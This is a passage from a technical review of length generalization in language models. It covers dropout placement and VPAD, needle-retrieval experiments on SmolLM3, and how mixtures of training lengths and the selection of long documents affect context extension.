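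Weight decay surprisingly sped up the decline, even though it is a standard defense against overfitting. In the parentheses experiment by Li's team, it pushed models toward more consistent rules. A preference for small weights may favor a solution that is simple at the training length but doesn't extend beyond it. This is a guess, and Vasylenko's team doesn't identify what changes inside the network during the decline.

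In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) found the same decline with longer training in recurrent models, which compress the text so far into a state of fixed size. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) found that high learning rates (larger training updates) made a one-layer linear recurrent network worse beyond its training length, whereas earlier research on transformers had found the opposite.

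### Why the placement of dropout matters

Vasylenko's team reduced the decline with dropout, a regularization method. During training, dropout sets each number in a vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining numbers by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. Dropout is off at test time.

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and each attention or feedforward block adds its output to that vector. Dropout usually acts on the block's output just before this addition. The next block then normalizes the running vector by dividing it by its root mean square, and passes the result to its weight matrices. The order of dropout and normalization matters. For example, with p = 0.5, dropout might remove the second and fourth numbers of the vector (1, 1, 1, 1).

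| Order of operations | Vector that reaches the weight matrices | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Test time, no dropout | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Dropout, then normalization | (1.41, 0, 1.41, 0) | 0.71 |
| Normalization, then dropout | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 1 |

Dropout doubles the surviving numbers, which raises the mean square from 1 to 2. If normalization comes afterward, it divides everything by 1.41, which leaves the mean 29 percent too low. The weights therefore adapt to inputs that differ systematically from those at test time.

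In a real transformer, dropout affects only the latest block's output and not the whole running vector. Let κ be the mean square of that output divided by the mean square of the whole vector. For wide networks, Vasylenko and colleagues prove that the mean in training is the mean at test time multiplied by

1 / √(1 + κ × p/(1 − p))

With κ = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the factor is 0.91. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the entries of a vector are independent and have the same distribution.

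Applying dropout after normalization fixes the mean, but the variance is still too large, as the last row of the table shows. The researchers therefore designed variance-preserving affine dropout (VPAD), which also rescales and shifts each token's vector so that its mean and variance match their values at test time.

In the models trained from scratch, dropout in the standard place gave worse results than no dropout, both in predicting long texts and in finding one fact hidden in a long input (needle retrieval). On 8K-token inputs, the needle retrieval score was about 50 out of 100 with VPAD and under 30 with simple dropout after normalization. These are averages over three random starts.

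Sparse attention, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, also helped. The RULER scores below are for models trained on 2K sequences.

| Attention | Regularization | 2K (trained) | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Weight decay | 40.4 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Softmax | VPAD | 44.2 | 34.8 | 12.3 |
| Sparse | Weight decay | 44.0 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| Sparse | VPAD | 48.1 | 37.3 | 21.6 |

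The two softmax models score nearly the same at the training length, but at twice that length one scores eleven times as high as the other. The VPAD models were trained without weight decay, so the gap reflects both adding dropout and removing weight decay.

The formulas explain why dropout in the standard place does harm. They don't involve sequence length, so they can't explain why well-placed dropout helps on longer inputs in particular. The evidence for that benefit is purely experimental.

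Vasylenko's team also uses the placement of dropout to explain a conflicting result from 2024, when Zhou's team found that dropout with p = 0.2 severely impaired generalization to longer numbers in addition. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the addition experiment with dropout after normalization. The string-editing models also used dropout (0.3 in 2021 and 0.2 in 2024) and still overfit to their training lengths.

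### Needle retrieval at 64 times the training length

The largest test used SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers started from a checkpoint from its training on 4K-token sequences. They limited the layers with rotary encoding to the most recent 4K tokens and let the layers without position encoding attend to the whole input. They then trained the model on another 1 billion tokens, again in 4K sequences.

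Because of the limit, the rotary layers never had to handle a distance longer than those in training. Even so, the model's needle score was 100 at 4K tokens and 0 at 8K. The table shows the results of continued training with different kinds of regularization. The last column is the average over eight ordinary benchmarks with short inputs, on which the original model scored 68.8.

| Continued training | Needle, 8K | Needle, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K | Short inputs |
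|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, no dropout | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 68.5 |
| Standard dropout, p = 0.3 | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 | 67.1 |
| Dropout after normalization, p = 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 | 65.7 |
| VPAD, p = 0.3 | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 | 67.2 |
| VPAD, p = 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 80.4 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 69.2 |

With dropout after normalization, the model found the needle every time in inputs of 256K tokens, 64 times its training length. In the control (first row), the same amount of extra training without dropout changed almost nothing, so the gain didn't come from the additional tokens.

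Needle retrieval is the easiest of these tests, so the perfect score overstates how well the model handles long inputs. On the full RULER benchmark, the score fell from about 75 at the training length to about 25 at eight times that length. Strong dropout also lowered RULER scores at familiar lengths by 6 to 9 points and scores on short inputs by 2 to 3. With p = 0.1, these drops were smaller or absent, but most of the gain at long lengths disappeared as well.

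Averaging the weights of ten checkpoints from SmolLM3's original training run, with the same limit on the rotary layers, raised the needle score at 8K from 0 to 41.2 without further training. None of those checkpoints had been trained on sequences longer than 4K tokens.

Dropout doesn't remove the dilution of attention on long inputs. One version, trained on 8K sequences, combined VPAD with a method that multiplies the attention scores by a factor that depends on the input and its length. On the part of the long-input benchmark HELMET that tests learning from many examples in the prompt, the score at 512K tokens was 68.0 with VPAD alone and 76.2 with both. This suggests that overfitting and dilution are separate problems.

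### Different outcomes from the same lengths

Vasylenko's models trained from scratch all used sequences of one length, yet their scores at 8K ranged from almost zero to more than 20, so the length distribution can't determine the outcome by itself. This is consistent with the threshold Kawata and colleagues prove for the max-sum ratio R, because their proof assumes one fixed training procedure. The same R may lead to a different result under another procedure.

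How well a transformer handles longer inputs can depend even on its random initial weights. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained transformers to add numbers with the digits in reverse order, using examples of up to 16 digits, along with examples of two easier versions of the task with up to 32 digits. Accuracy up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed stable. Between 17 and 32 digits, accuracy fluctuated during training and differed considerably among five random starts on the same dataset.

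Longer training can also help a model generalize. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) tests whether transformers learn the structure of sentences, for example when turning a statement into a question. Average accuracy on a new kind of sentence was below 40 percent when training stopped at peak accuracy on familiar sentences, but rose to nearly 90 percent with much longer training. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) reports large gains on tests of new combinations from reconsidering when to stop training.

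Neither paper's main result concerns length, so they don't contradict the decline in Vasylenko's models, but they do rule out a general recommendation to stop early. In all these cases, accuracy on data similar to the training set was a poor guide to when to stop training. *The Devil is in the Detail* concludes that developers need a separate validation set for the kind of generalization they want. For length, that means testing on longer inputs throughout training.

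### The objection that the length never varied

Vasylenko's main runs all used a training length of 2K, so they show that the training procedure matters but not how much the length distribution does. Adding a small share of 8K sequences might have delayed or prevented the decline, but these runs didn't test that.

The distribution of training lengths probably matters a good deal. When Variš and Bojar changed the range, the output lengths changed with it, although in the translation experiment the amount of training data also differed between ranges. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained recurrent models from scratch at several sequence lengths and found that longer training sequences led to better generalization, and that larger models needed longer sequences.

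SmolLM3 allows a rough comparison for transformers. Its released version trained on about 100 billion tokens beyond the checkpoint that Vasylenko's team used, with sequences of up to 64K. The team's best dropout model trained on only 1.5 billion tokens beyond that checkpoint, with sequences of up to 8K. On the HELMET test, the released model scored 78.2 at 64K tokens, against 72.8 for the dropout model, but at 128K it dropped to 4.6 while the dropout model scored 74.1. The released model did better only at 32K and 64K. The two were about level at 16K, and the dropout model led by 62.5 to 54.5 at 8K. Adjusting the released model's rotary encoding raised its 128K score to 83.3, so part of its failure came from position encoding rather than overfitting.

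Training with a fixed window also doesn't limit a model to one dependency distance. The 2K models were trained on web text. If the documents were mostly short, like those in the web corpora that Freeburg counted, the distribution of dependency distances was skewed, which might contribute to the decline.

Kawata's team varied the length distribution but stopped training its three-layer models at 90 percent accuracy, while Vasylenko's team varied training duration and regularization but kept the length fixed. Varying both the mixture of lengths and the training duration for the same model, and testing it on longer inputs throughout, would show whether a more even mixture prevents the decline or only postpones it.

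## Length mixtures in the training of large language models

Developers of large language models mostly change the mixture of training lengths late, when they extend a model's context window. They pretrain on short sequences, then train the base model further on longer sequences of raw text. This second stage, called continued pre-training, uses a small share of the training tokens, so researchers can repeat it with different mixtures and compare the resulting models.

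### Why extrapolation isn't enough

A model with rotary encoding accepts inputs of any length, but an input longer than those in training contains distances between tokens that never occurred in training. A common remedy is to reduce the rotation angles, so that a long distance produces about as much rotation as a shorter one did before. Developers can do this without any training, but the benefit is limited. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Fu's team in which models extended with minimal training failed even at needle retrieval. The models needed billions of tokens of long documents to learn the task robustly.

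Training on longer sequences without adjusting the rotary position angles also works badly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares ways to extend a coding model's context from 8,192 tokens. On 64K-token RULER inputs, the model scored 0.33 with unchanged angles, 0.52 with slower rotation in every layer, and 0.64 with angles rescaled only in the layers that attend to the whole input. However, the last run also trained on sequences of up to 128K tokens rather than 64K.

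Token budgets for this stage range from under 20 billion tokens to 840 billion, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models. Many developers raise the maximum length in steps, as in *IQuest-Q1* (2026), where it goes from 32K to 128K to 512K. Most of the data can still be short when the maximum is long. In the 256K stage of *ZGCM-1* (2026), 71 percent of the tokens come from the range up to 16K and only 17 percent from above 64K.

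### Balanced lengths against lengths near the target

In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the length distribution. They extended the context window of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model from 32K to 128K tokens, using 5 billion training tokens per run. The training examples were questions about long PDF documents. Another model wrote each question and answer from 8 to 15 consecutive pages, and the researchers paired them with the whole document, so the model being trained had to find the relevant pages.

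The balanced set used documents of 32 to 50 pages. Its examples ranged from about 33K to 127K tokens and averaged 85K, and 24 percent had at least 100K. The set biased toward the target used documents of 50 to 100 pages. Its examples averaged 114K tokens, and 84 percent had at least 100K. The scores below are averages over three tests of long-document questions.

| Training questions | Lengths | Score at 64K | Score at 128K | Average |
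|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 52.2 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| Facts from one page | Balanced | 56.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Facts from one page | Biased | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.4 |
| Facts from several pages | Balanced | 58.0 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Facts from several pages | Biased | 57.7 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| Calculations and comparisons | Balanced | 57.3 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| Calculations and comparisons | Biased | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.8 |

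Wang's team concludes that a model has to learn retrieval across many positions and distances rather than at one target length. The table supports a weaker claim, because the balanced set's average lead shrinks from 1.6 points at 64K to 0.5 at 128K, and the 0.5-point lead comes entirely from the calculation questions. At 128K, training mostly near that length gave no advantage but did little harm.

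The two sets also differ in more than length. The longer documents have about 1,700 tokens per page and the shorter ones about 2,200, so they are probably different kinds of documents. With the same token budget, the biased set contains about a quarter fewer questions. The score differences are also small enough to be partly chance. In a separate experiment, Wang's team replaced 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the long data with short data, and the long-document score fell from 57.7 to 55.6, 57.0, 57.0 and 56.6, respectively. There is no obvious reason why replacing 20 percent should hurt the most, so a gap of one or two points between single runs doesn't mean much.

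A training set with a biased length distribution may also be less biased in its dependency distances. If the question follows the document and the relevant pages can be anywhere in it, 114K-token documents train the model on distances up to 114K tokens, so the distribution of distances is much flatter than the distribution of lengths.

Wang's team trained the final model on balanced lengths and a mixture of question types. They also tested it on inputs of 256K and 512K tokens, which they made by adding unrelated documents on both sides of the original one. Its score fell only from 55.8 at 128K to 55.1 at 256K and 52.5 at 512K, while the original model scored 38.1 and 19.5 at the two longer lengths. The final model generalized well to inputs up to four times as long as its longest training sequence. The test doesn't show that balanced lengths caused this, because the team didn't test a model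 trained on the biased set on these longer inputs. Unrelated documents may also be easier to ignore than more pages of the same report.

### The same window with different documents

Holding sequence length fixed gives a stronger test of what makes long sequences useful. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Tencent extended the context window of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to 128K tokens. Each run used 6 billion tokens in 128K-token sequences, and only the documents in those sequences differed between runs.

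One run packed documents together to fill the context window, while another used randomly chosen natural documents of at least 128K tokens. The two models scored about the same on 8K inputs, but the gap grew with test length. At 128K, the model trained on natural documents led by about 2.5 points on HELMET and 3.3 on RULER.

The researchers then looked for the most useful documents in the pool of 3 million long ones. Their best method has an existing language model predict each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a *key token* if its probability given the full text is at least e⁻² (about 14 percent) and at least e² (about 7.4) times its probability given the shorter text. For example, a character's name that appears for the first time in 30,000 tokens is a key token if its probability is 1 percent given the recent text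 and 20 percent given all of it. A rise from 0.1 to 5 percent doesn't count, because the token is still hard to predict with the full text.

The method keeps a document if more than 5 percent of its tokens are key tokens. To save computation, it scores only the first 64K tokens and ignores the first 4,096 of those. When the team scored the full 128K, about 52,000 of the 3 million documents passed, or 1.7 percent. The table shows averages over three training runs and all test lengths from 8K to 128K.

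| Documents in the 128K sequences | HELMET | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | 50.3 | 76.8 |
| Long, picked at random | 51.1 | 78.0 |
| Long, without the most and least compressible | 50.1 | 77.7 |
| Long, with the largest average gain from distant text | 53.4 | 79.7 |
| Long, with many key tokens | 55.6 | 81.3 |

Selecting long documents for key tokens raised scores by 4.5 points on HELMET and 3.3 on RULER compared with choosing long documents at random. Filtering for general text quality did not improve scores, and neither did asking a language model whether later passages depended on earlier ones.

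The sequence length was the same in every row, so it can't explain the differences. The runs differed in how often the model could improve a prediction by using information from far back. In a packed window, most earlier text is unrelated to the current document, so the model learns little about using distant text even if it attends to it. Natural long documents contain more long dependencies, and documents with many key tokens contain the most. This explanation also fits the 8K results, since a packed document can easily contain dependencies of a few thousand tokens.

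The case for dependency distance is strong but indirect. A key token depends on something more than 4,096 tokens back, which could mean 5,000 or 100,000. Jia's team also doesn't report the lengths of the packed documents, so part of the gap between packed and natural sequences may come from differences in content. The team did test whether selection helps only because it picks more books or papers. Resampling the selected documents to match the original mix of domains changed the scores by at most 0.3 points.

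The gains were mostly in retrieval. On HELMET's recall test at 128K, where the model looks up a value in a long list, the score rose from 62.8 to 83.5. Scores on counting and variable-tracking tasks didn't improve consistently. One reason may be that tokens predictable from distant text are often repetitions, such as names or terms. Selecting for key tokens would then mainly give the model more practice at finding earlier occurrences, which is close to what an induction head does.

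Results in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) suggest that training at a long context length doesn't guarantee good performance at that length. The paper describes a model trained on 100 billion tokens at 256K, in a stage meant mainly to prepare it for agentic work. At lengths up to 128K, it came within about five RULER points of a model from a dedicated long-context stage, but at 256K it was 14 points behind.

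### Making long documents from short ones

Long natural documents are scarce, so some researchers build them. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Stanford's Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter models from scratch on 200 million tokens of web text plus synthetic rewrites of the same pages. They either shuffled the rewrites among the other documents or joined all the rewrites of a page into one document, with the original last.

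With the same texts and the same 4,096-token training window, stitching lowered prediction error on ordinary web text, and lowered it more on long computer science papers. The earlier text in a stitched window is about the same subject as the current text, so it can help the model predict what comes next. But stitching also let Kim's team train for more passes through the data before overfitting, and it improved predictions on documents shorter than 600 tokens. Training on long dependencies therefore explains at most part of the gain.

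The Olmo team took existing papers of 32K to 64K tokens and inserted synthetic tasks at random points. Some tasks involve counting how many times certain words occur in the preceding section. Others involve writing a summary, quiz or dialogue based on passages scattered through it. Adding these documents raised RULER scores above those from natural papers alone. However, RULER includes counting tasks, so part of that gain may come from training on similar tasks.

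The type of task in a long sequence can matter far more than the sequence's length. Wang's team also trained models to transcribe every page of a long document. Those examples were about as long as the question examples, at 96K tokens on average, but the long-document score fell from 50.6 to 33.2. Much of the drop came from the model becoming less likely to follow instructions, and 5 billion tokens of instruction training raised the score to 53.8. The models trained on questions still scored higher without this extra stage.

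### How much of the data should be long

Training on long documents alone usually makes a model worse on short inputs. In an early Olmo experiment with 10 billion tokens, a mixture with 66 percent long data lowered scores on a set of ordinary benchmarks by 2.5 points, while one with 34 percent long data lowered them by 0.8 points. The team chose the second mixture, often written 66/34 (short to long), and used 50 billion tokens of it to train its 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion to train its 32-billion-parameter model.

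This mixture is still extremely skewed when counted by documents. The long documents supply 34 percent of the tokens but make up only about 1 percent of the documents (about 800,000 of 80 million). The short documents average around 400 tokens.

Mathematics scores fell by more than the average during the long-context stage, from 59.8 to 54.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.7 to 61.4 for the larger model. Scores on general questions barely changed or rose slightly. The Olmo team doesn't isolate the cause of the drop, but the preceding training stage had raised mathematics scores sharply, so they had more room to fall.

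The way long documents are packed into the window also matters. Ordinary packing can split a 40,000-token paper between two windows, so its end cannot attend to its beginning. The Olmo team used best-fit packing, which looks for combinations of documents that fill a window with fewer cuts. With the same training documents, this substantially improved long-context scores.

Gao's team varied the ratio of long to short data more systematically. They trained Llama-3-8B, which had an 8K context window, on 5 billion tokens in sequences of up to 64K. The long data consisted of 64K chunks of single books or code repositories, and the short data consisted of packed documents. Performance on short inputs fell as the share of long data rose. Average performance on long inputs peaked at 60 percent long data.

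The researchers saw that peak only because they tested the models after instruction tuning, a further stage of training on questions and answers. Before tuning, models trained on a high proportion of long data scored better on retrieval, but after tuning, the scores of models trained on too much long data fell drastically. Gao's team suspects that a model specialized in long documents is a poor starting point for ordinary instruction tuning. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore choose the wrong mixture.

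Gao's 60 percent and Olmo's 34 percent look contradictory, but the exact ratio may not matter much. Jia's team tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-3B with 10 billion tokens:

| Short/long | HELMET, random long documents | HELMET, selected long documents | Short inputs, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66/34 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| 50/50 | 51.6 | 55.4 | 59.9 |
| 34/66 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 59.3 |

Changing the ratio moved the HELMET score by at most 1.6 points, while the choice of long documents moved it by about 4 to 5. The original model scored 60.1 on short inputs, and every mixture nearly preserved that score. Training on long documents alone lowered it to between 59.0 and 59.5.

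The shares differ considerably between studies, and all the studies report small losses on short inputs. Their short-input tests differ, so the losses in the last column can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Share of long tokens | Short-input score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 60% | 66.0 → 65.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | 34% | 60.1 → 59.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 100% | 66.5 → 65.5 |

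Wang's team could use long data alone, probably because their examples were questions with short answers, so the model kept practicing the format of the short tests. The quality of the short data matters too. When Gao's team filled the 40 percent short portion with different kinds of text, the average score on short inputs ranged from 63.0 to 65.5, a wider gap than the drop from extending the context with the best mix. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) gives 25 to 30 percent long data as the usual recommendation. *Flora* (2025), a study of training on artificially joined instruction examples, finds that a few extremely long samples are enough for long inputs and that more short samples protect performance on short inputs.

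### Training beyond the length of the test

Gao's team also tested whether a model intended for use at 64K tokens should be trained at 64K. They took a model already trained on 20 billion tokens at a maximum length of 64K and trained it on another 4 billion at either 64K or 512K. They evaluated both versions on the same tests at 64K.

| Further training | Looking up a value | Questions with retrieved text | Ranking documents | Learning from examples |
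|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 52.7 | 22.8 | 70.6 |
| 4 billion tokens at 64K | 95.0 | 56.4 | 28.0 | 78.8 |
| 4 billion tokens at 512K | 98.5 | 56.9 | 32.9 | 79.2 |

The model trained at 512K did better on every task, though two of the differences are small. Gao and colleagues explain this by counting dependencies. Suppose a model can learn a dependency that spans exactly d tokens only from examples of that span, and that such dependencies are equally likely to start anywhere. A document of n × d tokens then has (n − 1)(d − 1) more of them than n separate documents of d tokens.

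With d = 65,536 and n = 8, one document of 512K tokens contains 458,753 spans of length d, while eight documents of 64K contain only one each. Both sets have the same number of tokens, but a dependency that long can hardly occur in the shorter documents. The assumptions are too strict, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model that has learned to look back 60,000 tokens will surely be of some use at 65,536. The count still explains why a model gets the least practice at the longest distances within its window, and why a developer might want training sequences well above the length the model has to handle.

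### When extra long data brings nothing

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes extending the model's context to 64K tokens in two steps. In test runs, raising the share of long documents, namely code repositories, books and long web pages, didn't improve scores on RULER or HELMET. The team therefore used the data mixture from the end of pretraining, with longer sequences and slower rotation in the position embeddings.

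That mixture already contained some naturally long documents, so the experiment tests the effect of having more long data rather than having any, and it covers lengths up to 64K. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B Base* page lists the released model's RULER scores as 76.4 at 32K, 67.9 at 64K and 61.0 at 128K, which is twice its longest training sequence. Llama 3.2 3B, a model of the same size, scored 77.6, 72.9 and 71.3, so SmolLM3's recipe was competitive at 32K but could be improved at longer lengths.

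The Mellum developers had an even less favorable result when they added Olmo's long-document mixture to their own data and left everything else unchanged. RULER scores dropped by 2 to 3 points at every length, and the various mixtures they tried gave nearly the same scores. Scores after 30 billion tokens of training were within about a point of the final scores at 117 billion.

Jia's study suggests that the benefit of long training documents depends heavily on which ones are chosen. On Qwen2.5-3B, replacing a third of a short-document mixture with random long documents raised the HELMET score by only 1.3 points and the RULER score by 1.4, while replacing the same third with selected documents raised them by 5.9 and 4.7. The gain from random documents is so small that it could easily disappear in another model or mixture, especially a mixture that already has some long documents. A developer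 who adds books and repositories without selecting them may therefore see no improvement.

The benefit is also larger at the longest lengths. In a similar comparison at 256K, random long documents raised the RULER score at that length from 67.4 to 73.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 43.7 to 53.1 for Olmo 3 7B. SmolLM3's developers had no reason to test at 256K, and an average over shorter lengths would have missed most of this gain.

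Selecting documents doesn't always work either. The Olmo team found that a filter based on key tokens did no better than their simple filter, which measures how far a document can be compressed and discards the extremes. Jia's team reproduced this result by keeping the middle 60 percent of documents by key-token density. This rule discards the documents with the most key tokens, which helped most in the Jia team's own experiments. The Olmo team's other rule, which discards only the bottom 20 percent, keeps those documents but mixes them with many ordinary ones.

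Model design complicates all these comparisons. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues found that four seemingly minor architectural choices strongly affect how well a model extends to longer contexts. Mellum, SmolLM3, Llama and Qwen differ in several such respects, so the same data could well help one model and not another.

### How far the max-sum ratio applies

These results agree with the max-sum ratio R in one respect. Concentrating the training set on a single length, even the target length, isn't the best choice, and a mixture of lengths does at least as well. The experiments also confirm the broader finding from the copying task that what a model learns about using earlier tokens depends on the statistics of the data as well as its amount.

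The differences are larger. Kawata's transformers start from zero weights and can learn either of two rules, while continued pre-training starts from a model that almost certainly has induction heads already. Scores changed by a few points as the mixtures changed, but none of these studies found a threshold or checked whether the weaker models were using positional shortcuts. Their tests measure performance on longer inputs, whereas R mainly predicts errors on new layouts at lengths seen in training.

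R also gives long sequences less weight, which conflicts with the language model results. Kawata's task has only one prediction per sequence, whereas a language model predicts every token, so a longer document gives it more chances to learn long dependencies, as Gao's count shows. In Olmo's mixture, the long documents would make up less than a thousandth of the total if each document were weighted by 1/length. By that measure they should hardly matter, but similar mixtures clearly improved the models in Jia's experiments.

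There seems to be no published value of R for a natural corpus. Kawata and colleagues compute it only for artificial distributions. The nearest published figures are document lengths, such as Freeburg's medians, and token counts for broad length ranges, as in Olmo 3 and ZGCM-1.

A rough calculation shows what such a value would look like. Suppose document lengths are lognormal, with median m, and that their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of σ. For long enough documents,

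R ≈ exp(1.5σ²) / (m × σ × √(2π))

Freeburg gives a median document length of 244 tokens for a web corpus. With that median and an assumed σ of 1, R is about 0.007, the same as for about 140 lengths with equal weighted shares. R is this low even though the distribution is heavily skewed toward short documents, because it depends only on the shares of exact lengths, and a web corpus contains thousands of different lengths.

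Whether 0.007 is low enough depends on the number of triggers K, since the copying task requires R to be below about 1/K. In ordinary text nearly any token can serve as a trigger, which would put K in the tens of thousands and the required R far below 0.007. Language models trained on such text learn induction heads anyway, so the threshold can't apply to them in this form. The definition of length matters just as much. If documents in a fixed window can attend to one another, every training sequence has the same length, and R is 1 even though the corpus is the same.

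An analogue for language models would have to use dependency distances instead of document lengths. It would also have to group similar distances, because under rotary encoding a head that attends 1,000 tokens back gives nearly the same score to a token 1,001 back. Key tokens could supply the raw data if researchers also recorded how far back the useful text was. Jia's team found that the share of key tokens rises steadily toward the end of a document. But later tokens also have more text before them, so this trend doesn't give the distribution of distances.
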